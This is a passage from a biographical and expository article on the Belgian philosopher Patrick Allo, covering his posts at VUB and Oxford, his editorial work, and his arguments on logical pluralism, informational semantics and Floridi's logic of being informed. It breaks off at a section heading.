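# Patrick Allo: his career and his work on logic, information and the ethics of algorithms

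## Who is Patrick Allo, and what posts has he held?

Patrick Allo is a Belgian philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-speaking university in Brussels. He writes on logic, the philosophy of information and the epistemology of data science, the study of when the methods and results of data science justify belief. Logicians read him for his papers on the link between information and valid argument. Readers outside logic are more likely to know him from "The ethics of algorithms: Mapping the debate", a 2016 paper he wrote with Brent Mittelstadt, Luciano Floridi and two other colleagues.

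### The terms of his field

Floridi, an Italian philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, did more than anyone to establish the philosophy of information as a field. It studies what information is and applies informational concepts and methods to older philosophical problems, such as what knowledge is. Floridi and Allo (2006), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on logic and information, name a formal theory of information as one of the field's core problems. They also describe a gap between philosophers, who had asked how information relates to truth, meaning, perception and knowledge, and logicians and computer scientists, who had also studied information but risked narrowing it to what agents communicate and know. Much of Allo's work in logic lies between the two.

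Semantic information is information about the world, rather than a measure of signals or data. If a driver gets a text message that the bridge is closed, the semantic information is what the driver learns about the bridge. An engineer can work out how many bits the message takes up without considering what it means. Allo explains in *The Logic of 'Being Informed' Revisited and Revised* (2011) that holding a piece of information in Floridi's sense means holding data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful. If the bridge is in fact open, the message has misled the driver rather than informed them. Floridi (2006), in *The Logic of Being Informed*, calls the requirement of truthfulness the veridicality thesis.

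Not every logician accepts Floridi's account of information. Allo contrasts it with that of J. Michael Dunn, for whom information is what remains of knowledge after removing justification, truth, belief and even the thinker. On Dunn's account, any meaningful content counts as information, whether true or false. Allo says in the 2011 paper that Dunn's broad notion is fine for a logician, but Floridi's narrower one is more useful for the theory of knowledge.

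Logical consequence is the relation between premises and a conclusion that follows from them. For example, if either the bridge or the tunnel is open, and the bridge is closed, then the tunnel is open. Nobody disputes that inference in everyday reasoning, but systems of logic differ over other inferences. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, and some logicians find that absurd enough to build systems in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

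A level of abstraction is the set of features someone chooses for describing a system, which determines what the description can contain. A passenger describes a train by its departure time, platform and destination, while a maintenance engineer describes the same train by its voltage and axle load. The passenger can tell from the first description whether the train is late, but not whether its axles are overloaded. Floridi made the term central to his method, and Allo applied it to logic. In Allo's *Information and Logical Discrimination* (2012), the amount of content in a statement depends on the level of abstraction used to assess it, whereas the usual approach starts from a space of logical possibilities already in place.

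### Brussels, Oxford and Brussels again

Allo's earliest publication listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, is a report in Dutch on a workshop held in Brussels on 31 March 2003. The workshop was about processes, change and interaction in computer science and quantum physics. Allo joined VUB's philosophy department on 1 October 2003 and stayed until 30 September 2015, according to the page *Patrick Allo* on FRIS, the Flemish research portal.

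Allo held several posts during those twelve years, all of which FRIS records simply as membership. The best source for the early ones is a pair of footnotes on the first page of his paper *Local Information and Adaptive Consequence* (Allo, 2006). One gives his position as Research Assistant of the Fund for Scientific Research – Flanders, the public body that finances basic research in the Flemish part of Belgium. The other lists him as Junior Research Associate of the Information Ethics Group (IEG) at Oxford University's Computing Laboratory. He was still working towards his doctorate at the time, since PhilPeople's *Vrije Universiteit Brussel Department of Philosophy* lists him among the department's alumni with a PhD of 2007.

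Allo had a formal affiliation with Oxford before he had a doctorate, and about a decade before the fellowship that took him there. He held it alongside a Flemish research post and kept it after the doctorate. An undated contributor's note, *Patrick Allo*, on The Portobello Bookshop's website describes him as a postdoctoral fellow at VUB's Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science (CLPS) who is also affiliated with the Information Ethics Group. It gives his subject as the overlap between the philosophy of logic, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of knowledge and belief) and the philosophy of information.

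Jean Paul Van Bendegem founded CLPS in 1998 as a small research unit within the philosophy department and was its first director. According to the *Latest events* page of CLEA, the group that has since absorbed CLPS, the centre's research fell mainly into two clusters: the philosophy of mathematical practices, a descriptive and empirically informed study of mathematics, and the history of early modern science and its methods, especially Newton's. Van Bendegem came from the philosophy of mathematics. His 1983 thesis treated number theory, analysis, physics and logic within a finite empirical framework, according to CLEA's *Jean Paul van Bendegem*.

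Allo's work on logic belongs to neither cluster, though the first influenced his writing. "Polymath as an Epistemic Community", his 2024 chapter in a handbook on mathematical practice, is about the Polymath Project. The mathematician Timothy Gowers started the project in 2009 to find out whether a group could work together on a problem that does not naturally split into many small tasks. The collaborators worked in the comment threads of a blog. On his Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science profile, Allo includes mathematical practice and the effect of information technology on how researchers collaborate in a summary of his past work, and the chapter fits both.

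Allo still gave CLPS as his affiliation in the spring of 2015, when a conference accepted his extended abstract *Constructionism in Logic* (2015). According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, the University of Oxford then hosted him on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Individual Fellowship from the 2014 call, worth €195,454.80. These fellowships fund researchers to move, usually to another country. The project sought a theoretical foundation for information visualisation, starting from formal logic and the philosophy of information. Allo wrote or co-wrote the papers that CORDIS lists as the project's results, including the 2016 paper on the ethics of algorithms.

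FRIS lists no VUB membership for Allo between 30 September 2015 and 30 September 2017, which closely matches the fellowship's dates of 2015 to 2017. On 27 June 2016, Allo, Floridi and David Peter Simon held a workshop at the Oxford Internet Institute for philosophers and information architects (people who design how users find their way through online information). The Policy and Internet Blog's *Information Architecture meets the Philosophy of Information* (2016) describes the workshop as part of a project called "Logics of Visualisation".

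Allo then returned to Brussels. According to FRIS, he joined CLPS on 30 September 2017 and the university's department for history, archaeology, arts, philosophy and ethics the next day. FRIS lists four overlapping periods of membership in that department. One ran until October 2022, two ended in September 2021, and one that began on 8 April 2019 has no end date. The overlaps would be consistent with more than one part-time contract, but FRIS doesn't list ranks. In his profile on the Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science's website, *Patrick Allo*, he introduces himself as a part-time professor at the centre.

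That profile is undated, but it most likely describes his position at some point between 2017 and 2024. Allo was a postdoctoral fellow before he left for Oxford, so a text that calls him a professor in Brussels should be later than his return in 2017. The website belongs to CLPS as it was before 2024, when VUB merged the centre into a larger group.

In 2018 Allo also began helping to run the centre. Van Bendegem had headed CLPS until he retired that September. According to CLEA's profile *Karen François*, François, a philosopher of science at VUB, has managed CLPS since 2018 with three co-directors, Steffen Ducheyne, Bart Van Kerkhove and Allo. The Flemish fund that had employed Allo as a doctoral researcher also financed his research project on the epistemology of data science from January 2020 to December 2023.

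In 2024, CLPS merged with the Centre Leo Apostel (CLEA), an interdisciplinary centre at VUB founded in 1995 and named after the Belgian philosopher who inspired it. The merged group kept the name CLEA. François became its general director, and Francis Heylighen, who had headed the old CLEA, became research director. Allo co-directed CLPS when it was a separate centre, but that alone does not show that he co-directs the merged group.

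Allo nevertheless now belongs to the Centre Leo Apostel (CLEA). The Vrije Universiteit Brussel's research portal lists him under the centre in the entry *Springer (External organisation)*, and his open-ended department membership on FRIS also supports this. He is probably still a part-time professor, but the evidence for that title is the older profile.

It is less clear whether Allo still has a connection to Oxford. In the same profile he calls himself a Research Associate of the Digital Ethics Lab, a group at the Oxford Internet Institute, so some tie continued after the fellowship. The last dated link between him and the lab is his chapter on mathematics in data science in the lab's 2018 yearbook, which was published in 2019. The line in his profile is undated and the website is old, so it is not enough evidence to call him an Oxford associate today.

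### Editorial work

Allo's best-known book as an editor is *Putting Information First*, a collection on Floridi's philosophy. Apart from his work with Floridi, the books he has edited honour Van Bendegem. The first, *Modestly radical or radically modest* (2014, 209 pages), is a Festschrift, a volume of essays by colleagues, for Van Bendegem's sixtieth birthday. Sources disagree about who edited it with Allo. The bibliography on the page *Patrick Allo* at Philosophie.ch, the Swiss philosophy portal, lists Bart Van Kerkhove, Allo's later co-director at CLPS, while FRIS lists the logician Dov Gabbay. Van Kerkhove is more likely, since Gabbay edits the series in which the book appeared, and a cataloguer could easily have mistaken the series editor for the book's co-editor.

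The second book, *Laat ons niet ernstig blijven* (roughly "Let us not stay serious"), is in Dutch and dates from 2018, the year Van Bendegem retired. According to FRIS, Allo edited this tribute to the founder of CLPS with François and Ducheyne. They were three of the four people who took over the running of CLPS that year.

Allo is also connected to *Logique et Analyse*, a Belgian journal of logic and analytical philosophy, through Van Bendegem, who edited it for years and handled its correspondence from the VUB philosophy department in 2006. The journal has been published since 1958 by the national centre for research in logic, whose founders included Leo Apostel. Allo's first editorial work for the journal was a 2006 special issue, "Logic and the Philosophy of Information", which he co-edited with Floridi. The issue became free to read in 2014, according to a notice from the Society for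 the Philosophy of Information. The Philosophie.ch bibliography lists two more introductions that Allo co-wrote for the journal. He wrote one in 2014 with Giuseppe Primiero, a logician with whom he later published on adaptive reasoning, and the other in 2015 with Francesca Poggiolesi and Sonja Smets.

The documents suggest that Allo was a guest editor of particular issues, not a regular editor of the journal. The masthead of the issue he edited does not list him on the editorial committee, Logique et Analyse's *Table des matières* (2006). When Van Bendegem gave up the editorship, Jan Heylen and Peter Verdée succeeded him, according to a notice from the University of Connecticut, *Julian Schlöder* (2022).

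He also referees for *Synthese*, a journal of epistemology, logic and philosophy of science. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel portal lists this work as starting in January 2009, with no end date, at about two papers a year. His book reviews range more widely than his research. He has reviewed a collection in memory of Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who argued that people reason with limited time and knowledge, and Kees van Deemter's book in praise of vagueness.

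## What does Allo argue about logic and information?

Allo argues that how much information a statement carries depends on the logic one uses to assess it, and that no single logic is right for every purpose. He made the case at length in "Logical pluralism and semantic information" (2007), two years after a conference paper on the same theme, "Formalising Semantic Information: Lessons from Logical Pluralism". Over the next ten years he extended the argument to valid argument, belief and the way logicians build their systems.

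### Logical pluralism and information

In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published the theory that Allo set out to revise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, it was the first detailed theory of the information that messages themselves carry. Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured the content of a sentence by the possible states of the world that it rules out. "The bridge is closed" rules out every state in which the bridge is open, while "The bridge is open or it is not open" rules out nothing and so has no content. Each of their possible states is consistent and settles every question, so the theory assumes classical logic. Allo objects that theorists of information had assumed that there is one true logic.

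JC Beall and Greg Restall had already challenged that assumption in logic. They accept the standard definition of validity, on which an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, but point out that the definition does not specify what counts as a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism* calls their view case-based pluralism and traces much of the current debate to it. Allo adopts their three kinds of case in *Logisch Pluralisme en Informatie*, a short Dutch version of his argument.

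| Logic | What counts as a case | Does every case settle whether p? | Can a case support both p and not-p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A complete, consistent model | Yes | No |
| Intuitionistic | A construction, such as a stage in building a proof | No | No |
| Relevant | A situation, which may be a limited part of the world | No | Yes |

These logics differ on disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "the bridge or the tunnel is open" and "the bridge is not open" to "the tunnel is open". No classical model makes the premises true and the conclusion false. But a situation that supports both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" supports both premises, even if nothing in it supports "the tunnel is open". Beall and Restall accept both results. A monist, who believes in one true logic, could reject the inference by insisting on the most general kind of case, or keep it by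 insisting on the logic with the most theorems. Allo answers that the definition of validity gives no reason in advance to prefer either choice.

He then applies the point to information. The logician Jon Barwise had proposed that available information increases as possibilities decrease, and vice versa. If "possibility" has at least three legitimate readings, as "case" does, then there are at least three legitimate measures of content. Allo calls this informational pluralism.

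In one of Allo's examples, the same sentence has different content when said by Bertie, who reasons classically, and Bertus, who reasons intuitionistically. Let p be a mathematical conjecture. When Bertie says "p or not-p", he rules out nothing, because every classical model makes one or the other true. Bertus says "p or not-p" only if he can prove p or refute it, so he rules out every construction that leaves the matter open. Bertie learns from this that Bertus has settled the conjecture.

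One objection is that the two men mean different things by "or" and "not". The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) that people who change the logic only change the meaning of the words, so they are not really disagreeing with anyone. If so, a good translation should remove the difference between Bertie and Bertus. Allo answers that translation works in only one direction. Bertus can read Bertie's message as the double negation of "p or not-p", which intuitionists accept for every p, and he rightly concludes that he has learned nothing. If he sends the double negation back, Bertie will recognise his own message, because classical logic treats a sentence and its double negation as equivalent. But Bertie cannot translate Bertus's "p or not-p" into anything informative unless he already accepts more than one logic.

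This answer depends on how much Bertie can say. In 1933 Kurt Gödel translated intuitionistic logic into classical logic with an extra operator for "it is provable that". Bertie can use that operator to report the message as "either p is provable, or it is provable that p is not provable". That is informative, and he can say it without giving up classical logic. The example therefore shows only that the basic classical vocabulary is too poor to express the message, and Allo wants it to show more than that.

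Allo's other example is harder to explain away as a matter of translation, because the sender and receiver share a language. Ed tells Greg, who is in the same control room, that the bridge is either open or not open. As a claim about the whole world, this rules out nothing. But the control room's information may not settle whether the bridge is open, since the cameras may not cover it. As a claim about what that information settles, Ed's message rules out every situation that leaves the state of the bridge undecided. Allo holds that the global and local assessments are compatible, and that neither is the one true measure of the message.

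### Informational semantics

The 2007 article made information depend on logic. In "Informational Semantics as a Third Alternative?" (2012), Allo and Edwin Mares, a specialist in relevant logic, tried instead to explain logic in terms of information. They start from the largely uncontroversial principle that a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when its content does not exceed their combined content.

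Logicians usually explain validity by models or by proofs. On the model-based account, an argument is valid if it preserves truth, meaning that any model of the premises is also a model of the conclusion. On the proof-based account, an argument is valid if accepted rules lead from the premises to the conclusion, and those rules also give words such as "and" and "if" their meaning. Defenders of classical logic tend to appeal to models, and defenders of intuitionistic logic to proofs. Allo and Mares offer information as a third basis for validity, which most clearly benefits relevant logic.

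They have to deal with a difficulty straight away. On a measure like Bar-Hillel and Carnap's, the content that a conclusion A adds to premises Γ is:

CONT(A | Γ) = the worlds where all of Γ is true, minus the worlds where A is true.

Nothing remains if and only if A is true in every world where Γ is true. This is the model-based definition of validity, so the principle about content seems to add nothing to it.

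In response, Allo and Mares start from how people obtain and combine information. Suppose a lamp is lit on a panel in a porter's lodge, and a diagram in an office shows that the lamp is wired to a smoke detector in the basement. Someone who combines these two pieces of information learns that there is smoke in the basement, although the basement need not contain any information about lamps or wiring. Richard Routley and Robert Meyer had built a relation like this into their models for relevant logic. On the informational reading, it holds between three situations, s, c and s′, when combining the information in s with the information in c yields information about s′. Critics had complained that the relation was a technical device and not a real account of meaning. Restall and Mares answered them in the 1990s with theories of how information flows between situations.

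With this relation, Allo and Mares can define the content that B adds to A, relative to a situation c:

CONT_c(B | A) = the situations one can learn about by combining A with the information in c, minus the situations that support B.

B follows from A if nothing remains when c is a logical situation, one that carries the constraints holding across all situations. If every situation is a complete and consistent world, this definition reduces to the classical one, while other choices give other logics. Someone reasoning in intuitionistic logic has only local information but keeps everything they learn. Someone reasoning in relevant logic also starts with local information, but may end up with information about a situation that does not contain all the information used in the reasoning.

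Content therefore depends on the level of abstraction. Suppose a language has the words "red" and "coloured", and a constraint that whatever is red is coloured. Its speakers cannot distinguish situations where a thing is red from those where it is red and coloured, so "it is coloured" adds nothing to "it is red". Allo and Mares start with such constraints and construct the possibilities to fit them, rather than the reverse. Using different distinctions to describe the world gives different possibilities, and so a different account of what follows from what.

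### Discrimination and deductive strength

Let p be "the car was blue" and q be "the driver was drunk". Classical logic allows each sentence to be only true or only false, which gives four cases. "p and not-p" holds in none of them, so in no case does it hold while q fails. The argument from "p and not-p" to q therefore counts as valid whatever q is, which logicians call explosion.

If a situation can support p, not-p, both or neither, and the same holds for q, there are sixteen cases instead of four. Four of them support both p and not-p, and two of those four do not support q, so the argument from "p and not-p" to q fails. The argument from q to "p or not-p" also fails, because some situations support q but neither p nor not-p. Dunn published a semantics along these lines in 1976.

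The additional cases allow finer distinctions. Suppose one police file contradicts itself about the colour of the car and another about the time of the crash. In classical logic everything follows from each file, so they have the same consequences, but in relevant logic their consequences differ. Conversely, if all contradictions are interchangeable in a logic, explosion follows. "p and not-p" follows from itself, so "q and not-q" follows from it too, and therefore so does q.

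A logic that draws finer distinctions often has to give up some inferences. From p one can infer "p or q", and from "p or q" and not-p, disjunctive syllogism gives q. A contradiction therefore implies any sentence, which is called explosion. Blocking explosion requires giving up a step in that reasoning, and relevant logicians usually give up disjunctive syllogism. The logician Lloyd Humberstone studied this trade-off in 2005 and found that, in many systems, logics that distinguish more sentences validate fewer arguments.

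Allo and Mares could have described all this in terms of truth, with some sentences both true and false and others neither. They prefer information because, on the truth-based reading, anyone who adopts relevant logic also needs a new theory of truth, and a pluralist might need several. The informational reading requires only that information be unevenly distributed. Since Allo and Mares require the information in a situation to be true of the world containing it, a consistent world contains no inconsistent situations. They include inconsistent situations only so that the logic can distinguish one contradiction from another.

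Graham Priest, who holds that some contradictions are true, objected in discussion that if discrimination is the central issue, algebra is a better way to study it. An algebraic model consists of little more than propositions and the order among them, so it is easy to see how fine its distinctions are. Allo and Mares accept the point about discrimination but reply that algebra leaves out where information comes from and how people combine it.

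Agustín Rayo raised the more awkward doubt that ordinary sets of possible worlds may be enough, and that any finer distinctions merely reflect the purposes of a particular inquiry. Allo and Mares concede that there may be little to say against this formally. They resist it because it would give classical logic a privileged place and make every further distinction a product of human ignorance or convenience, though a monist might well welcome both results. The mathematics is the same on the truth-based and informational readings, so no theorem can settle the choice between them. The strongest reason to adopt the informational reading is that it lets a pluralist accept several logics without also accepting several kinds of truth.

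### Harman's challenge

On this account, people who disagree about logic disagree about which logic is appropriate for analysing an inference. That assumes logic has some authority over reasoning, which the American philosopher Gilbert Harman questioned in *Change in View* (1986). For Harman, logic describes what follows from what, while reasoning is changing one's beliefs. Suppose Anna believes that the shop is open if its lights are on, and she sees that they are on, so it follows that the shop is open. Then she finds the door locked. Logic shows that her beliefs conflict, but not whether she should give up the rule about the lights or look for another door.

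The challenge also weakens a common argument for replacing classical logic. Revisionists can say that explosion is absurd because nobody with inconsistent beliefs should go on to believe everything. But if logic has no rules about belief, explosion doesn't require anyone to believe everything, so the argument gives no reason to revise logic. Allo (2015), in *Logic, Reasoning and Revision*, places Harman's scepticism in this dispute, with Meyer as an example of a revisionist.

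Francesco Orilia, a philosopher at the University of Macerata, reports John MacFarlane's view that an answer to Harman requires a "bridge principle" connecting logical consequence with norms for belief. One candidate is that if B follows from A, nobody ought to believe A while disbelieving B. This would forbid Anna from keeping the whole set of beliefs, without specifying which one to drop.

Allo replies with a formal model that, he argues, can capture the relation between logic and norms for belief. He builds it from epistemic and doxastic logic, the logics of knowledge and belief. Logicians in that field often rank possibilities by plausibility. In these models, a person believes whatever holds in all the most plausible possibilities, and new information changes the ranking. The same framework therefore covers both logical consequence and change of belief, which Harman had separated.

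A well-known flaw of simple models of this kind is that anyone who believes the premises automatically believes everything that follows from them, which makes a norm about drawing conclusions redundant. Allo had worked on a related problem in "The Many Faces of Closure and Introspection" (2013). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, he separates the closure of knowledge under logical consequence from the computation needed to reach a conclusion, and distinguishes more finely between implicit and explicit knowledge. That distinction matters for any answer to Harman, who writes about people who have to work out their conclusions.

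A formal model can show that logic and belief could be systematically connected, but a determined sceptic would then ask why anyone ought to respect the connection, which the model alone cannot show. The reply also has few visible citations. PhilArchive lists two later works that cite Allo's article, Darren Bradley's "Ought-contextualism and reasoning" (2021) and a paper by Allo himself.

That second paper, *Hard and Soft Logical Information* (2017), applies to logic a distinction between hard information, which is like knowledge, and soft information, which is like belief and may later have to be withdrawn. In a non-monotonic logic, a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, we may conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Allo argues that at least some of these logics rest on soft information,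 although philosophers usually regard all logical information as hard. This extends his informational account beyond the classical, intuitionistic and relevant systems he studied with Mares.

### Logics as designed artefacts

If different logics suit different purposes, logicians might be more like designers than discoverers. Allo develops this idea in *A Constructionist Philosophy of Logic* (2017), where he treats logical systems as conceptual artefacts produced by design. He had outlined his reasons in a 2015 conference abstract.

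Constructionism comes from Floridi, who holds that people can only know what they make. A watchmaker knows a watch through making it, while its owner knows it only by observing what it does. Allo draws a milder recommendation from this, that philosophers should engineer concepts as well as analyse them. A traditional analysis of logic succeeds if it agrees with the data, such as people's judgements about which arguments are good. A design has to meet its makers' own specification, in which agreement with the data is only one requirement.

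A specification is a standard for deciding, at a given level of abstraction, whether something works correctly or malfunctions. Suppose several people edit a database, and one adds an entry that contradicts another. A logic for querying the database malfunctions if it then yields the answer yes to every question. A mathematician working in a theory known to be consistent doesn't face this problem and may prefer classical logic for its greater deductive strength. Allo accepts that some logics are more general than others but argues that wider applicability always has a drawback.

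Designing a logic can also change the concepts it started from. Allo calls this a "splitting of notions", in which a logician formalises one concept and ends up with two. The word "or" is a standard example from relevant logic. In a weaker sense, "p or q" follows from p alone. In a stronger sense, it means that if p is false then q is true, which supports disjunctive syllogism. The argument for explosion uses the weaker sense to get from p to "p or q" and the stronger one to get from there to q, so on this diagnosis it equivocates. A driver who knows that the tunnel always opens when the bridge closes knows that "the bridge or the tunnel is open" in the stronger sense, and can infer that the tunnel is open on learning that the bridge is closed.

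Faced with such a split, Allo recommends giving up the familiar concept rather than distrusting the formal system for departing from the familiar word, because the trouble comes from mixing the concept with its refinements. He had considered a related view in "Noisy vs. Merely Equivocal Logics" (2012). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the view is that natural-language words such as "or" have all the properties classical logic gives them, but no single occurrence can show them all at once.

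### Do the logics really disagree?

A follower of Quine can object that relevant logicians, in distinguishing two senses of "or", concede that they mean something else by the word and so have not refuted the classical logician.

In 2013, the Norwegian philosopher Ole Hjortland tried to avoid the charge by getting two logics, LP and K3, out of a single calculus. Both use the same tables for "and", "or" and "not", in which a sentence can be true, false or have a middle value. LP counts the middle value as good enough for an argument to preserve, and K3 does not. As a result, explosion fails in LP but holds in K3. Hjortland concluded that one language can have more than one consequence relation without any change in what its words mean.

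Allo (2015), in *Synonymy and Intra-Theoretical Pluralism*, objects to Hjortland's view by considering which sentences are synonymous. In K3 any two contradictions entail each other, while in LP they need not. If sentences are synonymous exactly when they entail each other, then different sentences are synonymous in the two logics, and it is doubtful that the logics share a language. Allo then shows that a more general notion of synonymy can answer this objection. One could, for instance, require synonymous sentences to have the same value in every case, a test that gives the same results for LP and K3. But Allo thinks this reply leads to an equally damaging objection, that there is one logic after all, because the shared calculus begins to look like the real logic, and LP and K3 like two ways of using it.

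Allo argues that both objections arise only because the concepts in the debate, such as sameness of meaning, are too coarse to state a coherent pluralism. He does not conclude that pluralism is false. He is again splitting notions, this time the ones philosophers use to talk about logic. His position is consistent, but pluralists still have to supply better concepts.

In *Disagreement about logic*, Hjortland (2019) argues that Quine's thesis about meaning is compatible with genuine disagreement, so people who mean different things by "or" may still disagree about logic. This makes Quine's charge much less threatening, but it does not settle whether more than one logic is correct.

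Erik Stei (2020), in *Disagreement about logic from a pluralist perspective*, is more pessimistic. He examines the suggestion that pluralism is interesting only if the correct logics are at least potential rivals, and argues that such a pluralism is hard or even impossible to achieve. Pluralists could attempt it by treating "valid" like the word "I", which has one rule of use but refers to whoever says it. Stei considers three ways to use that idea and finds none convincing. In *Pluralism and Disagreement* (2023), a chapter of a book that cites Allo's paper on synonymy, he adds that pluralists cannot account for important parts of logical and mathematical practice, because they cannot explain how logics could be rivals.

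Stei's argument is a serious problem for a view of logics as designed tools. A logic for inconsistent databases and a logic for mathematics are not rivals, because they are designed for different tasks. Allo and Mares do allow that two people with the same task can disagree about which logic is appropriate for it. But if the specification for that task determines a single best logic, there is only one correct answer, and if it does not, the pluralist still has to explain what the two people disagree about.

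## How did Allo work with Luciano Floridi, and where did he disagree?

Allo and Floridi share a definition of semantic information that requires it to be true, but they disagree about what follows from it. Allo accepts Floridi's claim that being informed differs from both knowing and believing, but thinks the logic Floridi offered for it proves less than Floridi hoped. Allo also argues that requiring information to be true cannot rule out contradictory information.

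### The 2006 issue of *Logique et Analyse*

In the introduction to their 2006 special issue of Logique et Analyse (number 196), Floridi and Allo called for more dialogue between the philosophy of logic and the philosophy of information. Most of the issue's six papers deal with the view that holding information means having ruled out some ways the world might be. One problem with this view is that anyone who holds some information also seems to hold everything that follows from it. This problem, known as logical omniscience, is also familiar from models of belief.

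Mark Jago offers an account of what is possible for a thinker rather than weakening the logic. Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson defends Routley and Meyer's models for relevant logic as a way to capture what Bar-Hillel and Carnap called psychological information. Edwin Mares, later Allo's co-author, develops a theory of probability for informational connections that are not fully reliable. María José Frápolli and Francesc Camós keep classical logic but distinguish several kinds of necessary truth, to qualify the standard claim that such truths carry no information.

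Floridi and Allo each contributed a paper on what it is to be informed, and they had discussed the subject with each other. Allo largely finished his during a stay with the Information Ethics Group at Oxford. Floridi credits Allo's suggestions in three footnotes.

### Floridi's logic of being informed

Floridi distinguishes being informed from becoming informed. At a particular moment, a witness becomes informed that the suspect was with her, and she remains informed for as long as she holds that information. Floridi's logic is about being informed, and he writes I*p* for "the agent is informed that *p*."

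He chooses KTB, a modal logic whose models consist of states, which are ways things might be, and a relation that determines which states each state is linked to. I*p* is true at a state if *p* is true at every state it is linked to. In KTB every state is linked to itself, and links run both ways, but a state need not be linked to everything its neighbours are linked to.

Suppose there are three states in a row, and each has access to itself and its immediate neighbours. Let *p* be "the bridge is closed", which is true only in the first two states.

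| State | States it sees | Is *p* true? | Informed that *p*? | Informed that one is informed that *p*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 2, 3 | No | No | No |

At state 1 the agent is informed that the bridge is closed, because the bridge is closed in both states accessible from state 1. One of these is state 2, where the agent is not informed that the bridge is closed, so at state 1 the agent is not informed that it is informed of this. Since every state is accessible from itself, nobody in such a model can be informed of something false.

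Floridi borrows an argument for the truth requirement from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who wrote that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. Floridi suggests that people who think otherwise confuse holding the information that *p* with holding *p* as information. A traveller who believes a misprinted time in a timetable is only holding it as information, because it is false.

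Floridi defends the other feature with two examples. A dog can be informed that a stranger is approaching the house without being informed that it is so informed. A man can have the time of his train on a note in his pocket and have forgotten that the note is there. Beliefs and knowledge are mental states, so a perfectly self-aware thinker might have access to them simply by having them. Information doesn't have to be in a mind, and information about what one holds has to arrive through a further channel. People often do know what they are informed of, but Floridi attributes this to their holding the information in conscious minds.

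KTB also contains an axiom named after the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, by which, if *p* is true, the agent is informed that it is not informed that not-*p*. Floridi argues that an outside observer draws this inference and that the agent does not have to reflect on anything, although the axiom seems to describe the self-awareness he has just denied to dogs.

Floridi wanted the logic to account for knowledge as well as for messages and timetables. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described cases in 1963 in which someone has a justified true belief by luck and does not seem to know. Floridi considers the problem unsolvable, and suspects that the mistake is to assume that knowing something requires believing it. If knowledge is based on being informed instead, a computer or a company could have it without having beliefs.

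### Allo's partial states

Allo started from models, whereas Floridi had started from axioms. The states in Allo's models are partial. Each contains some sentences and may leave other questions open, and later states add to earlier ones. He uses an adaptive logic to decide which incoming data an agent can treat as information. Such a logic assumes that things are normal until the premises show otherwise, and here a conflict between data counts as abnormal.

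For example, a traffic controller receives three messages: the bridge is closed, the tunnel is open, and the bridge is open. The controller can treat "the tunnel is open" as information, because nothing contradicts it. The messages about the bridge contradict each other, so the controller can treat neither as information. If the controller then receives a fourth message that the tunnel is closed, the controller has to stop treating "the tunnel is open" as information.

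For Allo, being informed that *p* has an internal and an external side. Internally, the agent has received *p* and has access to nothing that contradicts it. Externally, the agent's state must be veridical, meaning that everything in it is true of the actual world. No sentence in the state can provide the information that the state is veridical. So if one controller's data are all true and another has a false message that nothing contradicts, the two may be unable to tell which of them is informed.

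Allo argues that the sceptical conclusion that nobody is ever really informed doesn't follow, because the internal side was never supposed to guarantee truth. He also uses his division to explain the two main features of Floridi's logic separately, assigning the lack of self-awareness to the internal side and the requirement of truth to the external side.

In the introduction, Floridi and Allo describe their accounts as compatible and suggest that Allo's independently supports the idea of a separate logic of information. They agree mostly on interpretation. Allo says there is no obvious way to translate sentences of one system into the other, and that KTB attributes some properties to being informed that his own account does not.

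### The 2011 revision

In *The Logic of 'Being Informed' Revisited and Revised*, Allo is more critical. Floridi had gone through a list of axioms and kept those that seemed right for being informed. Allo compares this to "working in the dark", since an axiom may fit the concept on the surface without anyone knowing why.

Allo's main concern is the difference between information and true belief. KTB separates information from belief, which can be false, and from knowledge, which is usually taken to be open to reflection. But the truth axiom cannot distinguish information from true belief, since both are true. When Allo raised the question, Floridi answered that belief is a mental state and being informed is not. Allo accepts this as a motivation but wants the formal account to show the difference. Unless it does, information looks like a poor substitute for true belief as a basis for knowledge.

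Allo distinguishes information from true belief by where a conclusion comes from. Suppose a passenger has read that the 10.30 to London is running and concludes that there is a train to London this morning. The 10.30 has been cancelled, but there is an 11.00 she has not heard about. Her conclusion is a true belief but not information, because it depends on a false datum. Allo proposes that an agent is informed of something only if it follows from the true part of the agent's basic data.

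If the data are sentences, this implies that an informed agent is also informed that it is informed, which Floridi denies. The true sentences are also true in every possibility they leave open, so the agent would hold at least the same information in each one. Allo avoids this result by treating data as differences in the world, such as the varying widths of tree rings. A thin ring may indicate a drought in one possibility and only a poor year for the tree in another, so an agent can have access to the ring without having access to everything it indicates. Allo had already begun to separate data from information in a 2008 paper which, according to PhilPeople, develops a combined logic for the two.

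The revised logic is also slightly weaker than KTB. Allo singles out one state as the actual world. Only that state has to see itself, and any state it sees has to see it in return. A dog is still informed of every truth of basic logic, in the idealised sense common to such models, but it does not have to be informed that whatever it is informed of is true. In KTB it does, because the agent counts as informed of every theorem of the logic.

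Allo keeps Brouwer's axiom, which is the least convincing part of both accounts. Suppose a signalling computer is informed that an alarm will sound unless it holds the information that the line is clear. If the line is blocked, the axiom implies that the computer is informed that it lacks this information. The computer is then also informed that the alarm will sound, although it has received no signal about the line. Allo secures the axiom by requiring that, in every possibility open to an agent, the agent's information does not rule out the actual world. He admits that he specifies only the result such a constraint must produce. The distinction between information and true belief does not depend on the axiom.

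### *Putting Information First*

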